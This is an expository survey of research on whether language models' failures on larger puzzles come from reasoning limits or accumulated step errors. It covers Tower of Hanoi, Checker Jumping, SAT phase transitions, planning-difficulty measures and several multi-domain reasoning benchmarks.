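If long answers cause the failures, a model should do much better when each request covers a single step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this with Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In each request, they gave the model a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

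Their system, called MAKER, then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a thinking mode. The system asked the model for each step repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If errors are independent, this kind of vote reduces an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a billion. The errors seemed close to independent, because in two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong both times.

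So adding disks did not make individual Hanoi steps harder for the models in this test. This is strong evidence that failures on larger Hanoi puzzles come mainly from carrying out many moves in one answer. The test doesn't show that the models could have found the strategy themselves, because the prompt supplied it.

Checker Jumping gives a different result. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé supplied the best strategy and compared three ways to carry it out: one long answer, an answer the model could break off and resume from the current position, and a separate request for each step. Separate requests generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could break off and resume.

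With separate requests, the model had no record of earlier steps, so it couldn't correct a mistake. LEAD gives it a chance to do so by looking several steps ahead when the model's answers disagree. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Checkers per color | Moves | Separate steps | Separate steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
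| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle 96% of the time but never solved the 255-move puzzle. A constant error rate can't produce this pattern. Pushkin and Abbé found that most steps had almost no errors, but a few were wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those few steps more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes lowers accuracy to 23%.

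At the hard steps, the models usually chose the right move but then miscopied the board, leaving out or adding a checker in a long row of identical ones. Larger puzzles have longer rows, so size made some individual steps harder. The hard steps also differed between models, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't depend on the puzzle alone.

Context from earlier steps sometimes helped GPT-5.2. With 15 checkers, it got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier and 100% when it started two steps earlier. Splitting a task into single steps therefore removes some errors but can also remove information that prevents others.

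### Measurements that separate the explanations

The explanation differs between puzzles. The Hanoi failures look mainly like errors in carrying out a long procedure. In Checker Jumping, a few difficult steps can stop even a model that has the right strategy. The River Crossing failures began too early for answer length to be the main cause. These cases can be distinguished by more detailed measurements, but not by an overall success rate.

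The most direct way to distinguish a limit of reasoning from a build-up of small errors is to measure accuracy per step, when all earlier steps are correct, at several puzzle sizes. If it stays constant while longer answers fail, small error rates multiplied over many steps may be enough to explain the failures. If it falls late in an answer, length is making the steps less reliable. If it is low at particular steps even when the model sees only the current position, those steps are hard in themselves. Averages can hide this last pattern, so a study should report accuracy for each step.

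The position of the first error can also help distinguish a limit of reasoning from a build-up of small errors. If the error rate per move is constant, that position doesn't depend on how many moves remain. The Apple researchers were surprised that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. Chance alone could explain this, since at an error rate of 0.7% per move, a quarter of first errors would come by about move 41 and another quarter after about move 200. Errors that cluster at the same move across many answers would instead suggest a hard step, as in Checker Jumping.

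Tasks that require deep search but have short answers don't require the model to write a long solution. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines search as a process in which the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. Following the binary rule in the ten-disk test is not search by this definition, because the move number already determines which disk moves.

Several studies find that accuracy falls with depth even when answers are short. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), the answer to each logic problem is 0 or 1. Several models from 2026 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing once a problem needed more than ten levels of deduction. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. The prompts also grew longer with depth, which could explain part of the decline.

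*LongReasonArena* (2025) avoids that problem in a word-search task by keeping the board the same size and lengthening only the hidden word. The reasoning model QwQ struggled when the search had to go 20 letters deep. But a model may write a long chain of reasoning before a short answer, so a decline on such a task could still come from small errors that build up along the chain.

Measuring the search itself can help separate a limit of reasoning from a build-up of small errors. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that models considered in a board game. On average, the models looked between 1.00 and 3.48 moves ahead, compared with an estimated four to six for people. This suggests a limit on search that isn't caused by having to write out a long solution.

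*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models can recover from errors by inserting mistakes into reasoning about school math problems. Models from the R1 family openly corrected fewer than 6% of the mistakes, yet in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer with the mistake still in the text. Because a visible error doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, a count of such errors can't simply be used in the product rule.

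Recovery is much rarer when a mistake has consequences outside the text. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether AI agents can both correct an error and repair its effects. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% when given a repair plan.

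## Does a larger instance mean a harder one?

Larger instances are often harder for a language model, but there are many exceptions. Computer scientists also measure an instance's *computational hardness*, which is how much work an algorithm must do to solve it. Ranking the same instances by size, by computational hardness and by difficulty for a model can give three different orders.

### Why the hardest formulas are in the middle

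The best-known example of hardness that varies at a fixed size is 3-SAT, a logic problem. A 3-SAT formula has *variables*, which can be true or false, and *clauses*, which each list three conditions on variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A clause holds if at least one of its conditions is met. The task is to find values that make every clause hold, or to show that none exist. The *ratio*, or density, of a formula is its number of clauses divided by its number of variables.

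The ratio of clauses to variables strongly affects how many solutions a random formula has. A clause fails only when all three of its claims are wrong, so it rules out one-eighth of all assignments. With n variables and m random clauses, the average number of solutions is 2^n × (7/8)^m. For 20 variables, that is about 348 solutions with 60 clauses, 12 with 85 clauses and 0.12 with 120 clauses. The average is misleading near the middle of this range, because a few formulas with many solutions pull it up. In large random formulas, the chance that a solution exists drops from almost 100% to almost 0% as the ratio passes about 4.27.

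Researchers in the early 1990s found that instances are hardest for solvers near the point where adding constraints sharply reduces the share that have a solution. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) covers several problems, including satisfiability and coloring the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same color. The solvers used backtracking, making one choice at a time and going back when they reached a contradiction. With few constraints, there are many solutions and a solver soon finds one. With many constraints, contradictions appear early, so a solver can reject large groups of possibilities. Between these extremes, many assignments satisfy almost every constraint, and a solver reaches a contradiction only late in its search.

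Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, used large experiments to show how to generate hard random formulas. For 3-SAT, solver effort peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes the same pattern in later experiments, with effort very low below the threshold, rising steeply at it and falling quickly above it. Adding clauses to a fixed number of variables therefore makes a typical formula harder at first and then easier. Countdown puzzles showed a similar easy-hard-easy pattern as they included more numbers.

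The settings used to generate instances can matter as much as their size. Cheeseman and colleagues attribute earlier reports that graph coloring was almost always easy to the random graphs used, which rarely fell near the boundary once the trivial parts were removed. They also studied the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest route through a set of cities, and found that the effort to solve it changed sharply with the variation in travel costs, even when the number of cities was fixed.

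Formulas with the same size and ratio of clauses to variables can still differ in difficulty. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *The Satisfiability Constraint Gap*, found formulas with relatively few constraints that were orders of magnitude harder than those in the middle of the transition. Most formulas with so few constraints are easy, so a small sample could miss the hard ones. A sudden change in whether solutions exist also doesn't guarantee hard instances. In 2-SAT, where each clause has two literals, *Critical Behavior in the Satisfiability of Random Boolean Expressions* puts the change at a ratio of 1, but known algorithms solve every 2-SAT formula quickly.

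Size still affects difficulty. Near the peak, the effort needed to solve a formula grows rapidly with the number of variables, and a formula with ten variables is easy for a computer at any ratio.

### Easy and hard puzzles with four numbers

Language models' accuracy can also vary greatly among instances of the same size. In the clearest example, o3's accuracy fell from 85% to 22% when Rahman and Mishra moved from an easier set of four-number 24 Game puzzles to a harder one.

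One reason may be the kind of arithmetic a puzzle needs. Five of the 25 easier puzzles need only multiplication, such as 1 × 1 × 3 × 8. The harder set includes 4, 4, 7, 7, which has the solution (4 − 4/7) × 7. A player who considers only whole numbers will miss it. Both puzzles have four numbers and a three-step solution, so neither the number of inputs nor the length of the solution explains why one is harder.

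However, the models always received the harder set after the easier one, in the same conversation. Rahman and Mishra noticed that a model that had wrongly decided a puzzle had no solution became more likely to say the same about later puzzles. Some of the drop may therefore come from the order of the sets. Giving the harder set first in half of the trials would have shown how much of the drop did.

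The harder set also includes three puzzles twice, so its score is based on only 22 different puzzles. One of the 22 is also in the easier set, which probably made the two sets look slightly more alike than they should have.

### Formulas that are hard for solvers but not for models

If size doesn't determine difficulty, solver effort might be a better guide. Random 3-SAT formulas can't easily test this, because solver effort changes along with the ratio of clauses to variables. A model that responded only to the number of clauses could produce a curve that seemed to track solver effort.

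Verma's *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (July 2026) separated the two with formulas based on graphs. Each line in a graph is a variable, and each point requires either an odd or an even number of its lines to be true. Adding up the true lines at every point counts each true line twice, once at each end, so the total is always even. If an odd number of points require an odd count, the total would have to be odd, so the formula has no solution.

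This argument is short, but the solvers in the study can't use it directly because they work by *resolution*, a rule that combines two clauses into a new one. For a ladder graph, which has two rails joined by rungs, the shortest resolution proof stays fairly short as the graph grows. The proof's length grows exponentially for an expander, a graph so well connected that no large part is easy to cut off.

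The two kinds of formula can still have almost the same size and density. With 40 points, the expander formula has 60 variables and 160 clauses, or 2.67 clauses per variable. The ladder formula has 58 variables and 152 clauses, or 2.62 clauses per variable. At this size, the solver Glucose reached on average 51 times as many conflicts, or dead ends, on the expander formulas as on the ladder formulas. The expander formulas were also harder for five other solvers, by factors of 32 to 227.

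Verma then asked three language models whether each formula had a solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of formula | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, no solution | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder, no solution | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random with ratio 6, no solution | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Random with ratio 3, has a solution | 92 | 100 | 38 |

If the same formulas were hard for models and solvers, all three models would have done better on ladders. Llama 3.3 did 20 percentage points better and Mistral Large 3 did 17 points better, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse (before rounding). On average, the models did 1.7 points better on ladders, a gap that chance could easily produce. Among the formulas with no solution, the random ones were the easiest for Glucose, but two of the three models almost never answered them correctly.

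The scores are hard to interpret because the models gave only yes-or-no answers. A model that always answered "yes, there is a solution" would score 100% in the last row and 0% in the others. Llama 4's results on the two random types match this pattern exactly. The differences between expanders and ladders may therefore come from models judging formulas by their surface features, with little reasoning. Mistral Large 3 gave no clear answer 29% of the time, and those cases counted as wrong.

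The formulas given to the models were also small, with only 12 to 30 variables, because the models' accuracy approached the floor on larger ones. Between 12 and 24 variables, the solver's average effort differed by a factor of only 3.3 to 3.6, far less than the 51-fold gap at 60 variables. The study is good evidence that a modest difference in solver effort doesn't reliably predict these models' answers, but it can't show whether a 51-fold difference would.

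A second experiment changed only how a formula was written. Pigeonhole formulas describe the impossible task of putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two in the same hole. Verma wrote five of them in their standard form, then made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the order of the text. The logic and the length of the shortest proof stayed the same. Llama 3.3 got all five standard versions right but only 6.7% of the rewritten ones. Llama 4 got none of the standard versions right and 6.7% of the rewritten ones.

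Llama 3.3 may have recognized the usual text of the famous pigeonhole problem. In a further test, it wrongly labeled 19% of solvable lookalikes of that problem as unsolvable, compared with 2% of similar random formulas. But Llama 4 showed almost no such effect, so recognition isn't a general explanation for the results.

The amount of reasoning didn't follow solver effort either. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, used its whole budget of 16,384 tokens on all 28 random unsolvable formulas for which it gave an answer, and got one right. Among the other formulas, it typically wrote more about ladders than about expanders. With twice the budget and larger formulas, it typically wrote more about expanders, but that difference could have been chance.

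These results are less surprising given that hardness depends on the method. Expander formulas need very long proofs by resolution, but a solver that checked whether totals were odd or even could solve them quickly. A language model isn't running a resolution solver, so there is no strong reason to expect it to fail on the same instances.

A task that is hard for one planning program can be easy for another. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose actions in Blocksworld tasks with up to 20 blocks. The network solved all 90 test tasks, which had up to 488 blocks, while the classical planner LAMA solved 57. In Sokoban, a network trained in the same way solved 13 of 90 tasks, all among the 30 smallest, while LAMA solved 44, including all 30 of the smallest. For networks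 trained this way, small Sokoban tasks were thus harder than Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks.

### Plan length, object count and names

One can measure a planning instance by its number of objects or by the length of its shortest plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested how well several quick measures predict that length. They generated instances in seven domains and found the shortest plans by exhaustive search.

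The best predictor was h_add, a classical planning heuristic that needs no training. It solves a simplified version of the problem in which actions can make facts true but never false. It finds the earliest step at which each unmet goal could become true in that version, then adds up the step numbers.

In one of the two three-block Blocksworld tasks described earlier, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is A on B. Picking up A and stacking it takes two steps, so the score is 2, the same as the length of the shortest plan. In the other task, C starts on A, and the goal is A on B and B on C. B can be on C at step 2. A can be on B at step 3, after the hand takes C off A, picks up A and stacks it, because the simplified world lets the hand pick up A without first putting C down. The score is 2 + 3 = 5, and the shortest real plan has six actions.

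Debnath and colleagues compared the measures by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all the instances in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The table shows the correlation with shortest plan length in three domains. Logistics problems involve moving packages, and Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with meaningless names.

| Measure | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Average |
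|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_add | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Number of unmet goals | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Number of objects | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Object count is a useful but rough guide to plan length. In Logistics, the number of goals is a much better guide, probably because a package that is already in the right place adds to the object count without lengthening the plan.

The results cover only fairly easy instances. The search stopped after 12 steps or 5,000 states, and the researchers left out every instance it hadn't solved, including 74 of the 200 in Blocksworld. The measures might perform differently on longer plans.

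Plan length is also only one measure of difficulty. The researchers ran a different planner on 60 instances from each of the two Blocksworld domains and counted the states it examined. Object count had a rank correlation with the number of states examined of 0.92 in Blocksworld and 0.79 in Mystery Blocksworld, higher than its correlation with plan length in either domain. Counting blocks could therefore predict a planner's workload quite well in these domains.

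Neither comparison involves a language model's failures. Debnath and colleagues studied those by giving Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, 40 Blocksworld instances and replacing a growing share of the names with meaningless ones. The blocks, legal moves and shortest plans stayed the same.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

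The model solved 27 instances with the original names and 16 with all the names replaced. It attempted every instance, so the extra failures were all invalid plans. Replacing the names did not change the structure of any instance, so no measure of structure could have predicted this drop, even one that tracked plan length well.

The size of the renaming effect is uncertain and varies between models. The same model scored 30% on 40 ordinary Blocksworld instances and 35% on a separate set of 40 Mystery Blocksworld instances. The researchers point out that this isn't a fair test of renaming, because the instances differ. On the same two sets, Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 40% to 0%, and Gemma 2 9B from 40% to 27.5%. Newer models can be much less sensitive to names, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was on obfuscated planning tasks.

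Instance selection may also help explain why one model scored 67.5% on one set of ordinary Blocksworld instances and 30% on another. The renaming experiment used only instances that the search had solved within its limits, which may have made them easier on average. Two test sets from the same domain and generator can give very different scores.

### Difficulty levels set by a model's accuracy

Another approach is to define difficulty by how often a model fails, then look for generator settings that produce the desired rate. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, August 2026) does this for 15 types of puzzle. Ten types have English and Korean versions and five exist only in Korean, which makes 25 tasks. Each task has 100 puzzles at each of three levels (easy, medium and hard), for 7,500 in total. A program checks that every puzzle has exactly one answer, so the set can't include unsolvable instances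 like those in Apple's River Crossing test.

The reference model was Gemini 3 Flash at a medium reasoning setting. The aim was for it to solve about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, with a tolerance of 10 points either way. For each task, the researchers:

1. chose some generator settings to vary, such as the number of clues;
2. generated 100 puzzles for a level and measured the model's accuracy;
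3. changed the settings and repeated the test until the accuracy was in the target range and at least 10 points from the neighboring levels.

Eight of the puzzle types are direct translations. To compare the languages fairly, the researchers tuned the English version of each and used the same settings in Korean. All 51 levels they tuned directly ended up in range. Of the 24 Korean levels that used English settings, three were too easy, by 2 to 7 points.

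This method avoids floor and ceiling effects for the reference model. Under the item response model, a puzzle that a model solves 75% or 25% of the time still gives three-quarters of the maximum information about its ability. A designer who guessed at sizes might end up with three levels on which the model scores near 100% or near 0%.

The levels were tuned on particular batches of puzzles, so some could have landed in range by chance. With 100 puzzles and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Choi and colleagues therefore generated 50 new puzzles at each of 24 levels. Within every task, the levels stayed in order from easy to hard, and 20 of the 24 were still in range. The other four missed it by at most 7 points.

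The tuned settings show that size and difficulty can be only weakly linked. From the easy level to the hard level, the most obvious measure of size grew in only 8 of the 15 puzzle types, stayed fixed or moved irregularly in 5, and shrank in 2. The table gives examples, with the reference model's accuracy on both levels.

| Puzzle | Easy level | Hard level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle (SAT) | 9 variables | 14 variables | 79% → 17% |
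| Sudoku | 9 × 9 grid, 41 cells filled in | 9 × 9 grid, 33 cells filled in | 81% → 23% |
| Korean dates | 34% of puzzles use a 60-day cycle | 91% use a 60-day cycle | 77% → 19% |
| English cipher | 20–24 letters, one cipher | 6–10 letters, two ciphers | 75% → 23% |
| Korean kinship | 4–5 family links, 15 irrelevant remarks | 2–3 family links, 112 irrelevant remarks | 77% → 31% |

In the kinship puzzle, people talk about a family photo, and the model has to work out how two of them are related and choose the right Korean term from 26 options. The chain of family links gets shorter from the easy level to the hard one, but the reference model's accuracy falls from 77% to 46% and then to 31%. A benchmark that measured difficulty by chain length would rank the levels in reverse order.

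The conversation also contains far more irrelevant remarks, and more of the puzzles involve close relatives, for whom Korean makes fine distinctions, such as using different words for a father's older and younger brothers. Because the levels change all of these together, the scores don't show which one makes the puzzles harder.

The count of 7 out of 15 also depends on how one defines size. The hard kinship puzzles have shorter chains but much longer conversations, so they are larger if one counts words. A hard Sudoku has 48 empty cells, compared with 40 in an easy one. The logic puzzle gains variables when it gets harder, but the number of clauses per variable also rises, from 4–6 to 8–12.

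The researchers also chose the settings themselves, and they didn't test whether larger Sudoku grids or longer kinship chains would be harder if everything else stayed the same. The result shows that a puzzle can become much harder without getting larger in the obvious way, but it doesn't show that size has no effect in those seven types.

### A level that is hard for one model and easy for another

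The researchers tuned the puzzles so that Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy would drop from 75% to 25%, so the drop isn't a discovery about that model. The results for other models are more informative. Among the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, accuracy fell at each step from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that the same settings are often difficult for different models, even when solver effort predicts that difficulty poorly.

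Accuracy at a given level can differ greatly between models, though. In a further test, Choi and colleagues retuned the English cipher puzzles with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82%, 55% and 21% on the three new levels, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 73%, 11% and 6% on the same puzzles. The order of difficulty was the same for both models, but Gemini 3 Flash rarely solved the puzzles that were "medium" for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

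Levels tuned to one model can also become too easy as models improve. GPT-5.5 averaged 85% over the whole benchmark and solved nearly all the Sudoku puzzles at every level. Researchers could retune the generators with a stronger reference model, but that would redefine "hard", so scores on the new levels wouldn't be directly comparable with scores on the old ones. A fixed size, such as 14 variables, keeps the same meaning over time.

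Which level is hardest sometimes differs between models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59% on the easy kinship puzzles, 54% on the medium ones and 77% on the hard ones, so it did best on the level where Gemini 3 Flash did worst. It may have been better at ignoring irrelevant remarks and so benefited from the shorter chains. Testing this would require varying the remarks and the chain length separately.

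## Do results from one puzzle family hold for others?

A model's success in one puzzle domain is a poor guide to its success in another, so the threshold size found by a difficulty sweep in Tower of Hanoi does not establish a general limit on the model's planning. The models in Apple's study could handle much longer solutions in Tower of Hanoi than in River Crossing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every Spanner task but only a third of the Sokoban tasks. Several benchmarks therefore vary both the domain and the difficulty.

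### Why a curve belongs to one domain

A model may have learned the standard procedure for some puzzles and not for others. The method for Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so a model may recall it instead of working it out. In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 12 NP-complete problems. The models did about equally well on Bandwidth, a problem about numbering the points of a graph so that connected points get nearby numbers. Yang and colleagues suspect that the problem was unfamiliar to all ten, but did not test this.

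Some domains also have a simple strategy that works at every size. In the April 2026 study by Utsho and colleagues, the input for a Rubik's Cube puzzle is the sequence of turns that scrambled the cube. A model can solve the puzzle without search by undoing those turns in reverse order. All six models solved levels one to three, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level six. If the models used this shortcut, their scores measure how reliably they reverse a list.

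Size means something different in each puzzle family. In a cryptarithmetic puzzle, such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, each letter stands for a different digit and the sum has to be correct. This example has eight different letters, so there are 1,814,400 ways to assign the digits. A puzzle can have at most ten different letters, which allow 3,628,800 ways. Once a puzzle has all ten, longer words only add columns to the sum, and each column is another constraint on the digits. In 3-SAT, by contrast, every new variable doubles the number of possible assignments.

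Results on one NP-complete problem may not hold for another, even though a program can translate any of them into any other in polynomial time, because the translation usually makes the instance larger. For example, translating the problem of coloring a graph of 20 points and 40 lines with three colors into a logic formula takes 60 variables, one for each pairing of point and color. It also takes 20 clauses to give every point a color and 120 to keep connected points different. A model that can handle only 30 variables could not solve the coloring problem this way. Yang and colleagues give this growth as a reason to test many problems, but they overstate it when they write that turning a route-planning problem into 3-SAT adds exponentially many variables, since a polynomial-time translation can add only polynomially many.

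### Five benchmarks with several domains

NPPC, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), can generate instances of 25 NP-complete problems, and the published results cover 12 of them. Models have to produce a solution instead of answering yes or no, so they can rarely succeed by guessing.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested far more models on 44 tasks, from adding up lists of numbers to Sudoku. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) used 300 grid puzzles from a Japanese puzzle community. Every model tried to solve each puzzle in a single answer, and most also attempted a smaller set in which they could make moves one at a time and check for broken rules. The other two benchmarks are PetriBench and the April 2026 study.

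| Source | Domains | Difficulty settings | Models | Examples of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, April 2025 | 12 NP-complete problems | 10 levels per problem, such as more variables and clauses | 10 | At the top level, nearly all scores were around 10% or lower, but one was above 50% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, September 2025 | 44 tasks | Size within each task; easy, medium and hard groups of different tasks | 101 | GPT-OSS-120B averaged 93% on the easy group and 59% on the hard group |
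| Waugh, March 2026 | 20 kinds of grid puzzle | Short, medium and long solutions | 51 | The best model's score ranged from 6.7% to 100% by kind of puzzle |
| Utsho and colleagues, April 2026 | 9 puzzles | 5 or more levels per puzzle | 6 | GPT-5 Pro reached level 1 in Sudoku and level 6 in satisfiability |
| Koussios and colleagues, September 2026 | 6 questions about Petri nets | 3 levels, with more relevant and irrelevant structure | 36 model configurations | GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the hard level ranged from 53% to 92% by task |

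"Domain" means quite different things across these benchmarks. PetriBench's six tasks all use the same kind of diagram and the same rules for moving tokens, whereas sorting a list and solving a Sudoku have little in common.

### Where accuracy falls, and how fast

Srivastava and colleagues found abrupt failures in several domains. Most of the open models they tested did well in Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. In matrix-chain problems, where the goal is to find the order of multiplying matrices that requires the fewest scalar multiplications, accuracy fell close to zero after 7 to 10 matrices. In arithmetic and sorting, accuracy declined gradually as the lists grew.

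Performance rose in one other domain and fell slowly in another. GPT-OSS improved from 78.0% to 90.4% in cryptarithmetic as the words got longer, perhaps because the extra columns act as clues. In graph coloring, it fell from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40, a considerable loss, though Srivastava and colleagues call it relatively stable. The decline may be slow because each point has to differ only from its neighbors, so a larger graph doesn't necessarily make any single choice harder.

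The spacing between sizes also affects whether a decline looks abrupt. Models scored 80% to 90% on 4 × 4 Sudoku grids and below 10% on 9 × 9 grids. Standard Sudoku has no grid between these two, since its blocks are square, and the larger grid has five times as many cells. Accuracy might have declined gradually if the researchers had kept the 9 × 9 grid and removed a few more digits at a time.

The April 2026 study scores each combination of model, puzzle and level as a pass or a failure, which makes abrupt changes likely. For example, all six models passed the first three levels of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth, and none passed the fifth. The models failed within a narrow range of levels, but pass-or-fail scores cannot show a fall in success rate from, say, 70% to 40%.

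NPPC has 90 instances at each level, which is enough to show a gradual decline. Accuracy fell across the levels in all 12 problems. In 3-SAT, the accuracy of most models accessed online fell from at least 80% to nearly zero, while DeepSeek-R1's fell more slowly, to 15% or less. However, the design made such a decline likely. After experts chose the settings for each level, the researchers used models' results to order similar settings and to avoid ranges in which every model succeeded or every model failed.

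In NPPC's Shortest Common Superstring problem, the task is to find a short string that contains all the given strings. At the tenth and hardest level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored above 50%, while every other model scored below 20%. The prompts at that level were more than 50,000 tokens long, so Yang and colleagues attribute Claude's score to its ability to handle long inputs. They didn't test harder levels because the other models had already failed, so Claude's threshold size in this domain is unknown.

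In PetriBench, the same model's accuracy can fall steeply from the easy level to the hard one on one task and only slightly on another. At its high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 fell from 98.5% to 93.5% when judging whether a transition (a step that moves tokens) could always occur again. It fell from 94.5% to 60.0% when judging whether the number of tokens could grow without limit. Koussios and colleagues also ran a finer sweep with 50 questions at each setting, and accuracy mostly declined smoothly.

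### Whether models keep the same order

A model that does better than another in one domain is more likely to do better in others, but there are large exceptions. The table shows three leading models' scores on PetriBench's hard level, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. The average gives equal weight to four groups: the first task, the second task, the third and fourth tasks, and the last two tasks.

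| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest steps that put enough tokens in a place | 53.2 | 54.8 | 74.0 |
| Count the states reachable within three steps | 86.2 | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Can the number of tokens grow without limit? | 69.0 | 54.5 | 50.5 |
| Can the net get stuck? | 92.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Can a given transition ever occur? | 91.0 | 90.5 | 58.5 |
| Can a given transition always occur again? | 91.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 |
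| Average | 77.8 | 71.7 | 56.5 |

Grok 4.6 was 21 points better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first task but 21 points worse on the average of all the tasks, so a researcher who tested only the first task would draw the wrong conclusion about which model was better overall. The first two tasks each have 400 questions per level, so chance cannot explain differences this large.

Koussios and colleagues found that a single overall score for each model accounted for 91.7% of the variation between models on the six tasks at the easy level, 87.3% at the medium level and 78.9% at the hard level. They conclude that harder questions bring out more specialized strengths. But part of the drop may have occurred because many of the weaker models were close to guessing on the hard questions, so their scores differed mostly by chance.

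Across 28 model configurations, PetriBench scores also had a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This is good evidence that PetriBench separates generally strong models from generally weak ones. But when scores range from near chance to near perfect, the correlation can be very high even if the two benchmarks order the top models differently.

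The other benchmarks contain similar exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 led on 7 of NPPC's 12 problems, and other models led on the remaining 5. GPT-5 Pro did best overall in the April 2026 study, but it failed at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, where DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, GPT-5.2 had the best score in 14 kinds of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1. Four of those 20 leads rest on only one or two solved puzzles, so they are very weak evidence.

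Models can differ in which kind of difficulty affects them. PetriBench's generator can add structure that determines the answer or irrelevant structure that only distracts. When the task was to decide whether a net can get stuck, distractors hurt Gemini 3.8 Flash much more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the fewest-steps task, Gemini was much less sensitive to them. Which of two models fails first can therefore depend on which setting a sweep raises.

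### Why "hard" in one domain is not "hard" in another

Utsho and colleagues treat their levels as comparable across puzzles and average the results at each level. The average pass rate drops most steeply between the third and fourth levels. But each puzzle's levels depend on a different setting, such as the number of disks, the number of clauses or the length of a scramble, and these settings have no common scale. If the researchers had started Tower of Hanoi with two more disks, the models would have failed at earlier levels without being any worse at the puzzle.

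How hard a puzzle looks depends partly on the size of its easiest level. Sudoku's easiest level already used a full 9 × 9 grid. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking passed it, and no model passed a higher level, so Sudoku looks like the hardest of the nine puzzles. Given Srivastava and colleagues' results, more models would probably have passed a first level with 4 × 4 grids, which would also have changed the average curve for all nine puzzles.

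In *BeyondBench*, the medium group consists of tasks about number sequences, while the hard group includes Sudoku and Tower of Hanoi. SmolLM3, a small open model, scored 9.7% on the medium group and 19.6% on the hard group, so the difficulty labels were in the wrong order for that model. *BeyondBench* describes the hard group as NP-complete, but the group includes matrix-chain problems, which a standard algorithm solves in polynomial time.

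*BeyondBench* also shrinks instances until the expected answer fits within a model's output limit. This prevents failures due to lack of space, but models with different limits may face instances of different sizes. For example, the suggested maximum for Tower of Hanoi is eight disks with a limit of 32,000 tokens and ten with a limit of 128,000. A difference between two models' average scores could partly reflect this difference in size.

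Waugh divided each kind of puzzle separately into short, medium and long groups, based on the number of moves the solution requires. GPT-5.2 solved all 15 puzzles in Norinori, a shading puzzle, including the five longest. No model solved more than one of the 15 in Heyawake, another shading puzzle, so GPT-5.2 failed at least four of the five shortest. An average over all the "short" puzzles would combine these Heyawake puzzles with much easier ones. Waugh found that the kind of puzzle explained 24% of the variation in solve rates, while the number of moves explained about 9%.

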